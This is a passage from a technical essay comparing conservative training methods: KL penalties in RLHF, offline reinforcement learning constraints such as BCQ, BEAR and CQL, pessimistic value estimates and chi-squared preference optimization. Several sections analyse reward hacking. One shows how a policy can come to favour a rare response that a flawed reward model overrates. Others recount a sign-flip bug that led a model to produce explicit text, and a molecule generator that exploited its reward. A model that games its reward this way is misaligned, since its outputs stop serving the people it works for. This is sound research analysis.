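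The KL penalty resembles the 2016 proposal, but there is no sign that it descended from it. The reference lists of *Sequence Tutor*, the dialogue paper and the GPT-2 paper lead back to control theory and don't include the Arbital page or MIRI's research agenda. Ziegler and colleagues say that they followed both Jaques papers, and Stiennon and colleagues credit earlier dialogue research. The one personal link is Paul Christiano, an author of both OpenAI papers, who debated conservative concepts with Yudkowsky in the Arbital comments. But he doubted there that designers needed to work on conservatism at all, so the link is weak evidence of influence. Calling the KL penalty a "descendant" of conservative concepts therefore describes their similarity and isn't a reliable account of where the penalty came from.

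### A one-in-a-million response

The first requirement was to exclude atypical cases. Suppose that for some prompt, the reference policy would write a certain atypical response once in a million times. Every ordinary response has a reward of 0, and the reward model gives the atypical one a reward of 5. The formula gives its share of the optimal policy:

| $\beta$ | Growth in weight, $e^{5/\beta}$ | Share of the optimal policy |
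|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1/2 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 1/3 | 3.27 million | 77% |
| 1/4 | 485 million | 99.8% |

At $\beta = 1$ the penalty looks like a good safeguard. At $\beta = 1/4$ the policy writes almost nothing else.

The reason is that the penalty for a rare response is finite. A policy that always wrote this response would be $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8 nats, from the reference. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 13.8 points of reward, which outweighs the gain of 5. At $\beta = 1/4$, it is only about 3.5, so the policy has a net gain. The divergence also grows slowly with rarity, since making the response a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats.

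In practice, $\beta$ can be lower than any value in the table. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own outputs. If a reward model overrated a strange summary by 5 on that scale, the summary's weight would grow by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

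Training doesn't always reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward on a test task and found that their policies fell well short of it after 2 million sampled continuations, though more training closed most of the gap. A policy also learns only from responses it writes, and the initial policy would be expected to write a one-in-a-million response only about twice in 2 million attempts. Some of the safety people see in practice may therefore come from stopping early rather than from the penalty, and a longer run could be less safe.

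No finite value of $\beta$ excludes the response completely. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive, so the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model does, and standard language models give at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens. The penalty reweights the responses the reference model allows, and the weights depend on the same reward model whose errors are the problem.

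Korbak and colleagues describe a way to exclude outputs completely. If a dialogue system must never curse, its designers can set the reference probability of any text containing a curse to zero, which amounts to a reward of minus infinity. This works because people can list curses, but applying it to the burrito problem would again require listing every poison.

The penalty also treats a harmful response the same as a harmless one if the reference is equally likely to write both. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL term, so training optimized for bad ratings while keeping the model close to natural language. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low. The team was asleep while the model trained, and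 by the end it continued even innocent openings with fluent, explicit text.

The other application in *Sequence Tutor*, generating drug-like molecules as strings of characters, also needed explicit limits. Jaques and colleagues noticed that a model could exploit their reward by writing "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they penalized any string that was shorter than every training example or had more consecutive carbons than any of them. These penalties draw a boundary around the positive examples, as the rule "odd numbers from 3 to 19" does in Yudkowsky's guessing game. They dealt with the two exploits the team had seen. With both the penalties and the reference model in place, the trained model still favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

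So the penalty fails the first requirement as written. It does discourage atypical responses, though, and that can be enough when $\beta$ is large and the error in the reward is modest.

The KL penalty does much better on the second requirement, admitting new ordinary cases. A reference model gives reasonable probability to sentences nobody has written before, so a new but normal summary incurs little penalty, just as a sixth burrito should. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference.

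The KL penalty also discourages responses that are good but unusual. It penalizes an excellent answer that the reference model would write once in a million times as much as an equally rare bizarre one. Taylor accepted a similar loss in her sandwich example. Developers training models to solve hard problems often want these unusual good answers.

### What current recipes do

Most RLHF still uses the penalty, but some developers have dropped it when training *reasoning models*, which write long chains of working before they answer. Developers usually train these models on problems with checkable answers. Lambert lists several published recipes that removed the penalty, including Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. He attributes the change to longer training runs and rewards that are less prone to overoptimization, and says that removing the penalty lets the model explore further.

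*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the KL penalty. RLHF is meant to improve a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but a reasoning model can end up a long way from its starting point, so the team considered the restriction unnecessary. They also replaced the learned reward model, because reward models are prone to exploitation, with a rule that gives an answer 1 if it matches the correct one and −1 otherwise.

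The same recipe relaxes a second limit. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question. GRPO normally caps the rise in a token's probability at 20% relative to the policy that generated the current batch. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore reach only 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. *DAPO* raises the cap to 28% so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. A conservative planner would be wary of unusual steps, but the designers deliberately made them easier to learn.

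Together, the changes in *DAPO* raised a model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 50. The published breakdown credits the gain to five other changes and doesn't list the removal of the penalty, so it doesn't show whether removing it helped. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

Other teams kept the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty maintained entropy more stably than *DAPO*'s methods did alone, and says that it also limits overfitting to spurious reward signals. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the objective and the policy stopped improving, so the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

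Some KL penalties have no fixed reference model. In most experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline trains from scratch and has no earlier model to stay near, so its penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the latest data. This limits the size of each update but not how far the policy can move over many updates. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its error rose during training.

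In these reasoning recipes, the main reasons to keep a KL term are stable training and varied outputs. An unreliable reward, a central concern for Stiennon and colleagues, worries developers less when they trust their answer checker.

Resets are now also used in RLHF, where the reward is still a learned model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gradually lowering $\beta$ worked better than holding it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model had proved good in the previous phase.

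In theory, though, resetting the reference and lowering $\beta$ can give the same optimum. If every phase converges, each one multiplies the policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the optimum in phase $i$ is the same as with a penalty of $\beta/i$ against the original reference. With $\beta = 1$, the one-in-a-million response moves down the table one row per phase, from 0.015% in the first to 99.8% in the fourth. No phase moves the policy more than about 2.4 nats from that phase's reference, but the final policy is almost 13.8 nats from the original.

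## Keeping offline learning to actions found in the data

Researchers have constrained offline reinforcement learning policies to the data in several ways. The *support constraint* is the closest to a conservative concept. It depends only on whether the data contain an action, not on how common the action is.

### How extrapolation error spreads

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name *extrapolation error* to unrealistic value estimates for actions missing from the data. The estimate for the untried third dose in the hospital example was one such error. These estimates can be too low or too high, but maximization selects the high ones, and each round of updates spreads the error to the estimates for earlier states.

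Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as an inequality. If $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds of updates and $\delta_k$ is the new error from round $k$, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a new error of 1 in every round, the bound on the accumulated error rises to 100. When Kumar and colleagues trained a policy on expert recordings of a simulated running robot, its actual returns were negative while its Q-values were enormous, no matter how many recordings they used.

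Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect by training two agents at once on a simulated hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other performed much worse in every trial. When the researchers gave an agent a million steps recorded from an expert, it soon came to prefer actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

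Random data can be safer to learn from than expert data, because a random policy tries nearly every action. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning often did well on such data. Levine and colleagues describe a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts without any special constraint, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably.

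### Density constraints

A *density constraint* keeps the new policy's probabilities near the behaviour policy's. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$D(\pi, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $D$ is a measure of divergence, such as KL. In practice, most methods subtract a penalty instead of enforcing a hard limit.

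Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared such penalties in a framework called BRAC. One version subtracts the penalty only when updating the policy. The other also subtracts it from the Q-value targets, so that an action loses value if it leads to situations where the policy would later depart from the data. They tested both on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each. The second version worked slightly better, but the choice of divergence made no consistent difference.

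The strength of each penalty was chosen by running the trained policies in the simulator. A hospital can't test policies on patients this way, and the learned Q-values couldn't replace the simulator runs because they were a poor guide to how well a policy performed.

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is simpler still. It takes an existing algorithm, TD3, and adds one term that rewards imitation. The policy maximizes the average over the data of

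$$\lambda Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, a list of numbers such as the forces on a robot's joints. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between earning reward and copying the data. On 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark whose scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, TD3+BC scored 979.3 in total. Pure imitation scored 595.3, and earlier published results for a version of BRAC add up to only 284.1. Both BRAC and TD3+BC use density constraints, so the details of an algorithm can matter more than the type of constraint.

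Fujimoto and Gu also found that the scores of the offline policies they tested varied widely between episodes, even after training had finished, so a policy with a good average score can still do very badly in some episodes.

Density constraints have a more basic drawback when most of the recorded behaviour is poor. Suppose the data contain a poor action 99% of the time, with a reward of 0, and a good action 1% of the time, with a reward of 1. With a KL penalty and $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best policy gives the good action a probability of

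$$\frac{0.01 \times e}{0.99 + 0.01 \times e} \approx 2.7\%$$

Always taking the good action would earn almost one point more than the behaviour policy does, but it would incur a KL penalty of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The learner therefore still takes the poor action 97% of the time, even though its estimates rank the good action higher.

Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this point by setting an upper limit on how far a density-constrained policy can improve on the behaviour policy. But the limit is loose for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it rules nothing out unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.000025.

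### Support constraints

A support constraint forbids only the actions that the data lack, or contain too rarely to count. In Kumar and colleagues' definition,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a threshold on the behaviour policy's probability, and the new policy may assign any probabilities to actions above it. In the example, the new policy can take the good action 100% of the time with a threshold of 0.5%, but can't take it at all with a threshold of 2%.

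Some definitions set the threshold to zero, including the one in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026). With a zero threshold, the constraint would not rule out any output of a language model, since every sequence of tokens has some probability. A KL penalty already satisfies that constraint, so a support constraint differs from a KL penalty only if its threshold is positive.

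A method can stay within the support without always choosing the best action. The same paper describes one called InAC, which weights the supported actions by their estimated value, regardless of how often they occur in the data. At a setting comparable to $\beta = 1$, it would take the good action 73% of the time.

### BCQ and BEAR

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), proposes actions using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Given a situation, the autoencoder generates several actions like those in the records. A second network adjusts each one by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. The method reduces to imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and adjustments.

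BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of the team's experiments. The hardest experiment used 100,000 steps of data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while imitation and standard reinforcement learning did poorly. The team also proved that a simplified version of BCQ, which stores values in a table, does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded situation if actions have predictable effects and the records contain complete episodes.

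Researchers disagree about whether BCQ is a support constraint. Mao and colleagues classify it as one, but Kumar and colleagues say that it implicitly keeps the whole distribution close to the data. The example suggests that they disagree because BCQ allows rare actions but seldom has them among its proposals. If a perfect generative model proposes ten actions, the good one is among them, and BCQ takes it, about 10% of the time. To reach 99%, BCQ would need about 460 proposals.

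Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to match the support more directly. It compares a few actions $x$ from the new policy with a few actions $y$ from the data, using a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(x, x') - 2\,\text{mean } k(x, y) + \text{mean } k(y, y')$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar actions and close to 0 for very different ones. The MMD is near zero if actions from different groups are as similar as actions from the same group. With many samples, the MMD would detect any difference in probabilities. With only four or five, it can barely distinguish a distribution from an even spread over the same range, so the policy can change how often it takes each action as long as its actions stay within that range. BEAR maximizes value while trying to keep the MMD below 0.05.

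The main BEAR experiment used a million steps of data from a half-trained policy on each of several simulated robots. Averaged over five runs, BEAR outperformed both BCQ and standard reinforcement learning, while BCQ mostly performed about as well as imitation. BEAR was also the only method that learned from both random and near-optimal data. Replacing BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL constraint gave worse results on two of the three robots compared.

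Later work makes this weak evidence for support constraints. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR at its recommended setting, the policy almost never satisfied the MMD limit, so BEAR was in effect applying a strong penalty. In their tests, a well-tuned KL penalty did about as well as MMD and clearly better than BCQ. They suggest that the data may have had little variety of actions within any one situation, and they expect the distinction to matter more in problems with a single decision. Choosing a whole response to a prompt is such a problem.

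### Learning without unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids extrapolation error in another way, by never evaluating an unseen action while it learns values. It estimates the value of a situation by taking an *expectile* of the recorded actions' values. An expectile is a kind of average that gives weight $\tau$ to values above it and $1 - \tau$ to values below it. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the best recorded value.

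In the example, the estimate is 0.01 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.5 at $\tau = 0.99$ and 0.91 at $\tau = 0.999$. The method can estimate the value of a rare good action, but only when $\tau$ is very close to 1.

IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that this step implicitly keeps the policy near the data. The ideal solution to this step has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, so at a setting equivalent to $\beta = 1$, the good action again has a probability of 2.7%.

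### How close this comes to a concept boundary

The support constraint is the closest match so far to the boundary that Yudkowsky wanted, because it excludes actions that are too rare in the data, however high their estimated values. Suppose the example also has a one-in-a-million action whose value the learner wrongly estimates at 2. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.1, a KL-penalized policy would take the good action 99.6% of the time if the overrated action were absent. When the overrated action is present, the policy takes it 69% of the time. A support constraint with a threshold of 0.5% excludes the overrated action and still allows the policy to take the good action every time.

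That comparison assumes that the learner knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. Usually it has to estimate them from the data, and errors can be dangerous. If recorded drivers steer left or right around an obstacle, a model with a single peak may put most of its probability in the middle and propose driving straight into it. BEAR draws its comparison actions from a single-peaked model. BCQ sometimes became unstable after 750,000 updates when Fujimoto and colleagues changed its settings slightly, and they suspected that the generative model had begun to generate actions unlike the data. Keeping to actions found in the data therefore depends on the accuracy of another learned model, which was also a problem with several of the techniques that Taylor and colleagues considered in 2016.

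Another problem is that an offline dataset records whatever people did, whether or not anyone approved of it, whereas someone had labelled the five burritos as burritos. If doctors gave a harmful dose 1% of the time, a threshold of 0.5% allows it. Accurate rewards would steer the policy away from that dose. But if the reward measures only blood pressure, and the dose lowers blood pressure while damaging the kidneys, the policy may give it to every patient. A KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ would have kept it uncommon if the dose raised the reward only modestly. If a random policy generated the data, the support includes almost every action, so the constraint excludes very little.

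Checking one action at a time can also miss an unusual plan. If a policy takes an action that has 1% probability under the behaviour policy ten times in a row, every step is within the support, but the behaviour policy would produce that sequence only once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Conservative planning has a similar gap if it checks only for unusual steps.

### Which constraints work best now

Mao and colleagues compared all these types on D4RL. The comparison includes SPOT, a later support method that estimates the behaviour policy's density explicitly, and their own method, ANQ, which allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. D4RL's AntMaze tasks require a simulated ant to reach a goal by combining parts of different recorded routes.

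| Method | Constraint | Walking and running, 15 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | support | 581.7 | 142.0 |
| BCQ | support | 968.0 | 142.8 |
| TD3+BC | density | 1013.2 | 120.2 |
| IQL | recorded actions only | 1033.1 | 392.4 |
| SPOT | support | 1139.9 | 359.6 |
| ANQ | near recorded actions | 1194.5 | 441.6 |

The three support methods are spread across almost the whole range, so the quality of the estimate seems to matter at least as much as the type of constraint. BEAR falls far behind BCQ here, reversing the original result. ANQ's lead comes from its own developers' tests, but a plausible explanation is that the method can improve on recorded actions without modelling the behaviour policy. When Mao and colleagues mixed expert data with random data, ANQ's advantage grew as the expert share fell.

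ANQ resembles a conservative concept in that it keeps the policy close to the example actions, but it allows larger departures from actions that did badly than from actions that did well. This makes sense for finding improvements, but it gives the policy the most freedom around the worst examples.

The tasks behind these scores are no longer demanding. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses a harder benchmark, OGBench. IQL does badly on some of OGBench's tasks. On four in which a robot arm moves two cubes, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) lists scores of 27, 1, 0 and 0 for IQL, against 97, 82, 93 and 25 for its own method. The new method's scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates them, but not by enough to explain the gap. The methods also estimate values differently, so the comparison doesn't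 show how much of the gap comes from the constraint.

Many of the newer methods use *flow models*, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small learned steps. Flow models can represent several separate peaks in the action distribution, such as steering left and steering right, which reduces one of the errors in earlier support methods. The newer methods still differ on which constraint to use. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) follows BRAC and ties both the policy and the value estimates to a flow model of the data. *LASER* (2026) argues for a support constraint instead, because a distance penalty may fail to stop unseen actions or limit improvement, depending on the distance used.

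*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) applies the support constraint to a language model, which it fine-tunes for managing online reviews. It starts with a KL constraint and then relaxes it toward an estimated support, so that the model can learn more from mediocre data. It estimates the support with a variational autoencoder, the type of model that BCQ uses to propose actions.

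Recent offline systems don't always rely on a constraint alone. In the more demanding of its two test settings, *Q-Flow* (2026) also trains a larger ensemble of Q-networks and uses deliberately pessimistic value estimates.

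## Conservative Q-learning and other pessimistic value estimates

A learner can stay near its data without an explicit limit on its policy if it lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Researchers call this *pessimism*. The learner judges each option by a low estimate of its value, lower where data are scarce, and the policy chooses the option with the highest estimate. In this respect, pessimism is closer to the 2016 proposal than policy constraints are, because a conservative concept also changes what counts as good without changing the search for it.

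### How conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates

The best-known pessimistic method is *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It chooses the Q-values that minimize

$$\alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)] \Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

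Here $\mu$ is a distribution over actions, usually the policy being trained, and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The first term pushes Q-values down on actions the policy favours, and the second pushes them up on actions in the data. The third is the ordinary fit to the training targets. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the first two terms.

When there is only one decision to make, the target is just the reward $r(a)$, and the best Q-values have an exact formula. With $\mu$ equal to the policy $\pi$, setting the derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ to zero gives

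$$\alpha\,(\pi(a) - \pi_\beta(a)) + \pi_\beta(a)\,(Q(a) - r(a)) = 0$$

and therefore

$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha \left( \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1 \right)$$

The estimate is lower than the reward for actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, and higher than the reward for actions that the policy takes less often.

Suppose the data contain one action 90% of the time, with a reward of 1.0, and another 10% of the time, with a reward of 1.2. The policy always takes the second action, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The estimates are then

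$$Q_1 = 1.0 - 0.05\,(0 - 1) = 1.05, \qquad Q_2 = 1.2 - 0.05\,(10 - 1) = 0.75$$

The second action is better, but it now looks worse because the policy takes it ten times as often as it appears in the data. If the policy switched to the first action, the estimates would become about 0.99 and 1.25, and the second action would look better again. "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" uses a much lower learning rate for the policy than for the Q-values to prevent this oscillation.

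Averaged over the policy's own actions, the underestimate is

$$\alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \left( \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1 \right) = \alpha \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a) - \pi_\beta(a))^2}{\pi_\beta(a)}$$

Expanding the square on the right gives the left-hand side, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The sum is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, which is never negative and is zero only when the policies are identical. In the example the divergence is 9, so the underestimate is $0.05 \times 9 = 0.45$.

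CQL therefore resembles the density constraints. The paper proves that the policy with the highest estimated value maximizes the return estimated from the data, minus $\alpha$ times this divergence. In the example, that policy takes the second action 28% of the time.

In practice, CQL chooses $\mu$ to favour the actions with the highest current Q-values. The first term then becomes $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is close to the largest Q-value when one action stands out, so training keeps pushing down the highest current estimates. The second term needs only the recorded actions, so CQL can do without the learned model of the behaviour policy that was a weak point of BCQ and BEAR.

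### What the two theorems guarantee

The paper's first two theorems concern the estimated value of a fixed policy $\pi$. Write $G[x]$ for the discounted total of a quantity $x$ over the present step and all later ones when following $\pi$. Theorem 3.1 covers a simpler version of CQL that only pushes Q-values down. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every recorded situation and every action,

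$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \le Q(s,a) - \alpha\, G\!\left[\frac{\mu}{\pi_\beta}\right] + G\!\left[\frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}\right]$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the estimate and $Q$ the true value. The last term is the most that chance could inflate the estimate. It shrinks as $n$, the number of times the data contain the action in that situation, grows. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on how noisy the rewards and outcomes are. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the noise, every estimate is at or below the true value.

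Theorem 3.2 covers the full method with $\mu = \pi$ and guarantees less. It bounds only the policy's average value in each recorded situation:

$$\hat{V}(s) \le V(s) - \alpha\, G\big[\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\big] + G\!\left[\frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of records of the situation. The estimated value of an individual action can still be too high, as it was for the second action, at 1.25, when the policy had stopped taking it. In exchange, the bound is tighter, because pushing up the values of recorded actions cancels some of the underestimate.

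Both theorems assume that the learner stores Q-values exactly in a table, that rewards are bounded, and that recorded rewards and outcomes are fair samples of the real ones. They also assume that every action has a nonzero probability in the data in every recorded situation. The team made this assumption to simplify the derivation, but it is a large one for a method meant to deal with missing actions. They extended the second theorem to linear models and an idealized kind of neural network, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

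The penalty adds up over a long task. If the policy in the example faced the same choice at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, its true value would be 120 and its estimated value 75.

### Benchmark results and the cost of too much pessimism

The CQL team tested the method on D4RL, mostly against published results for imitation, BEAR and BRAC. CQL had its largest advantage on datasets that mix good and bad behaviour, and on tasks that require combining parts of several recordings:

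| Task and data | Imitation | BEAR | BRAC (better version) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, half-trained policy | 29.0 | 47.6 | 32.3 | 58.0 |
| Hopping robot, random and expert data | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walking robot, random and expert data | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Kitchen robot, partial demonstrations | 33.8 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
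| Robot hand moving a ball, human data | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

On data from a single policy, the differences were mostly small, and no method worked on the last task. CQL's lead was also partly due to weak baselines such as BRAC, which TD3+BC later far outscored. On the Atari game Q\*bert, with 1% of another agent's recorded play, CQL scored 14,012 and the best alternative scored 384. With 10% of the data, an alternative outscored CQL on two of the five games.

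"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also tests whether CQL's estimates are low in practice. On three hopping-robot datasets, CQL underestimated its policy's return by 43, 11 and 7 points. The version of CQL that only pushes value estimates down underestimated by 151, 23 and 157 points. BEAR overestimated its own policy's return by 66, 1,399 and 4 points. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 Q-networks, another common safeguard, still gave overestimates in the thousands or more.

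Underestimates are harmless if they lower every option's value equally, but pessimism lowers some values more than others. In the two-action example, any $\alpha$ above 0.02 makes the better action appear worse when the policy always takes it. A larger $\alpha$ moves the best policy closer to the behaviour policy, so the learner misses improvements that its data support. A smaller $\alpha$ protects less against noise, and the right value depends on how noisy the data are.

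### Why a low estimate can be a good guide

CQL lowers its estimates according to how far the policy departs from the data. A more direct approach is to subtract an allowance for error from each estimate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows why this works.

Suppose a hospital has given treatment A to 100 patients, with an average outcome of 0.7, and treatment B to four patients, with an average of 0.9. B may have looked better by luck. If the hospital allows for this by subtracting $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of patients, the low estimates are $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ for A and $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ for B, so it chooses A.

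More generally, let $\hat{r}(a)$ be the estimate for action $a$, and let $\Gamma(a)$ be an allowance large enough that, with high probability, every true value $r(a)$ is within $\Gamma(a)$ of its estimate. If $\hat{a}$ is the action with the highest $\hat{r} - \Gamma$, then for any other action $a$,

$$r(\hat{a}) \ge \hat{r}(\hat{a}) - \Gamma(\hat{a}) \ge \hat{r}(a) - \Gamma(a) \ge r(a) - 2\Gamma(a)$$

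The first and last steps hold because the errors are within their allowances, and the middle step holds because $\hat{a}$ has the highest low estimate. The chosen action can therefore be worse than $a$ by at most $2\Gamma(a)$, which is small if the data cover $a$ well, even if they cover other actions badly.

A learner that takes the highest plain estimate has no such protection. Its loss also depends on $\Gamma(\hat{a})$, and $\hat{a}$ may be an action that the data barely cover and looked good by chance. Jin and colleagues call this problem *spurious correlation*. They prove that pessimism also removes it from sequences of decisions, by subtracting an allowance at every step. Online reinforcement learning often adds a similar quantity so that the system tries uncertain actions and learns about them. An offline learner can't try them, so it subtracts the quantity instead. *False Correlation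 Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states formally that, with high probability, each update is then no higher than the one the learner would make if it knew the environment.

This guarantees a policy competitive with the best one that the data cover well. If the data cover the optimal policy poorly, no method can reliably find it. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with a simple linear structure, no other method could do much better from the same data.

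How much data this takes depends on coverage. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage with a coefficient $C^*$, which is an upper bound on how often the optimal policy visits any combination of situation and action (the policy's *occupancy measure*) divided by how often that combination appears in the data. If the data come from the optimal policy, $C^*$ is 1. In a problem with one decision, choosing the action with the highest low estimate has an expected loss of at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ records, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 records, this bound is about 0.03 if the best action makes up 10% of the data and 0.1 if it makes up 1%.

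Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best action makes up more than half the data, choosing the most common action does better than pessimism, with an error that falls exponentially as data accumulate. But relying on this rule requires knowing that the best action is that common.

These methods also have no way to flag unclear cases, the fifth requirement drawn from the 2016 texts. Where the allowance is large, a KWIK learner would query a person, whereas a pessimistic learner gives the case a low value and chooses something else.

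### Chi-squared preference optimization

The same reasoning applies to the reward model in RLHF, which is also reliable mainly near its training data. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism for this problem and that a chi-squared penalty is strong enough.

Their argument starts with the error of the reward model. Let $\Delta(y)$ be its error on response $y$, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error on responses from the reference policy. Since those are the responses that labellers saw, $\varepsilon$ should be small. The average error on the trained policy's responses is an average over the reference policy's responses, reweighted by the probability ratio, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

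$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\Delta|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]} \cdot \varepsilon = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} \cdot \varepsilon$$

The chi-squared divergence thus limits how much less accurate the reward model can be on the new policy's responses. A chi-squared penalty grows faster than this limit as the policy moves away, so it can cancel the possible error. The remaining error is at most about $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ plus a small term, however far the policy moves. A KL penalty can't do the same, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have an enormous chi-squared divergence.

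An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. A safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of labelled comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the learner isn't told which. All other responses have a reward of 0. Neither rare response appears in any comparison about 14% of the time. The data then give no evidence about which one is good, and the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

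With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the KL-penalized policy then writes the bad response 96% of the time. Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues use, the policy writes it about 0.5% of the time and almost always gives the safe response. A larger $\beta$ would fix the KL policy in this example, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder example in which no value of $\beta$ works well.

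Their algorithm, *chi-squared preference optimization* ($\chi$PO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, $\chi$PO uses

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

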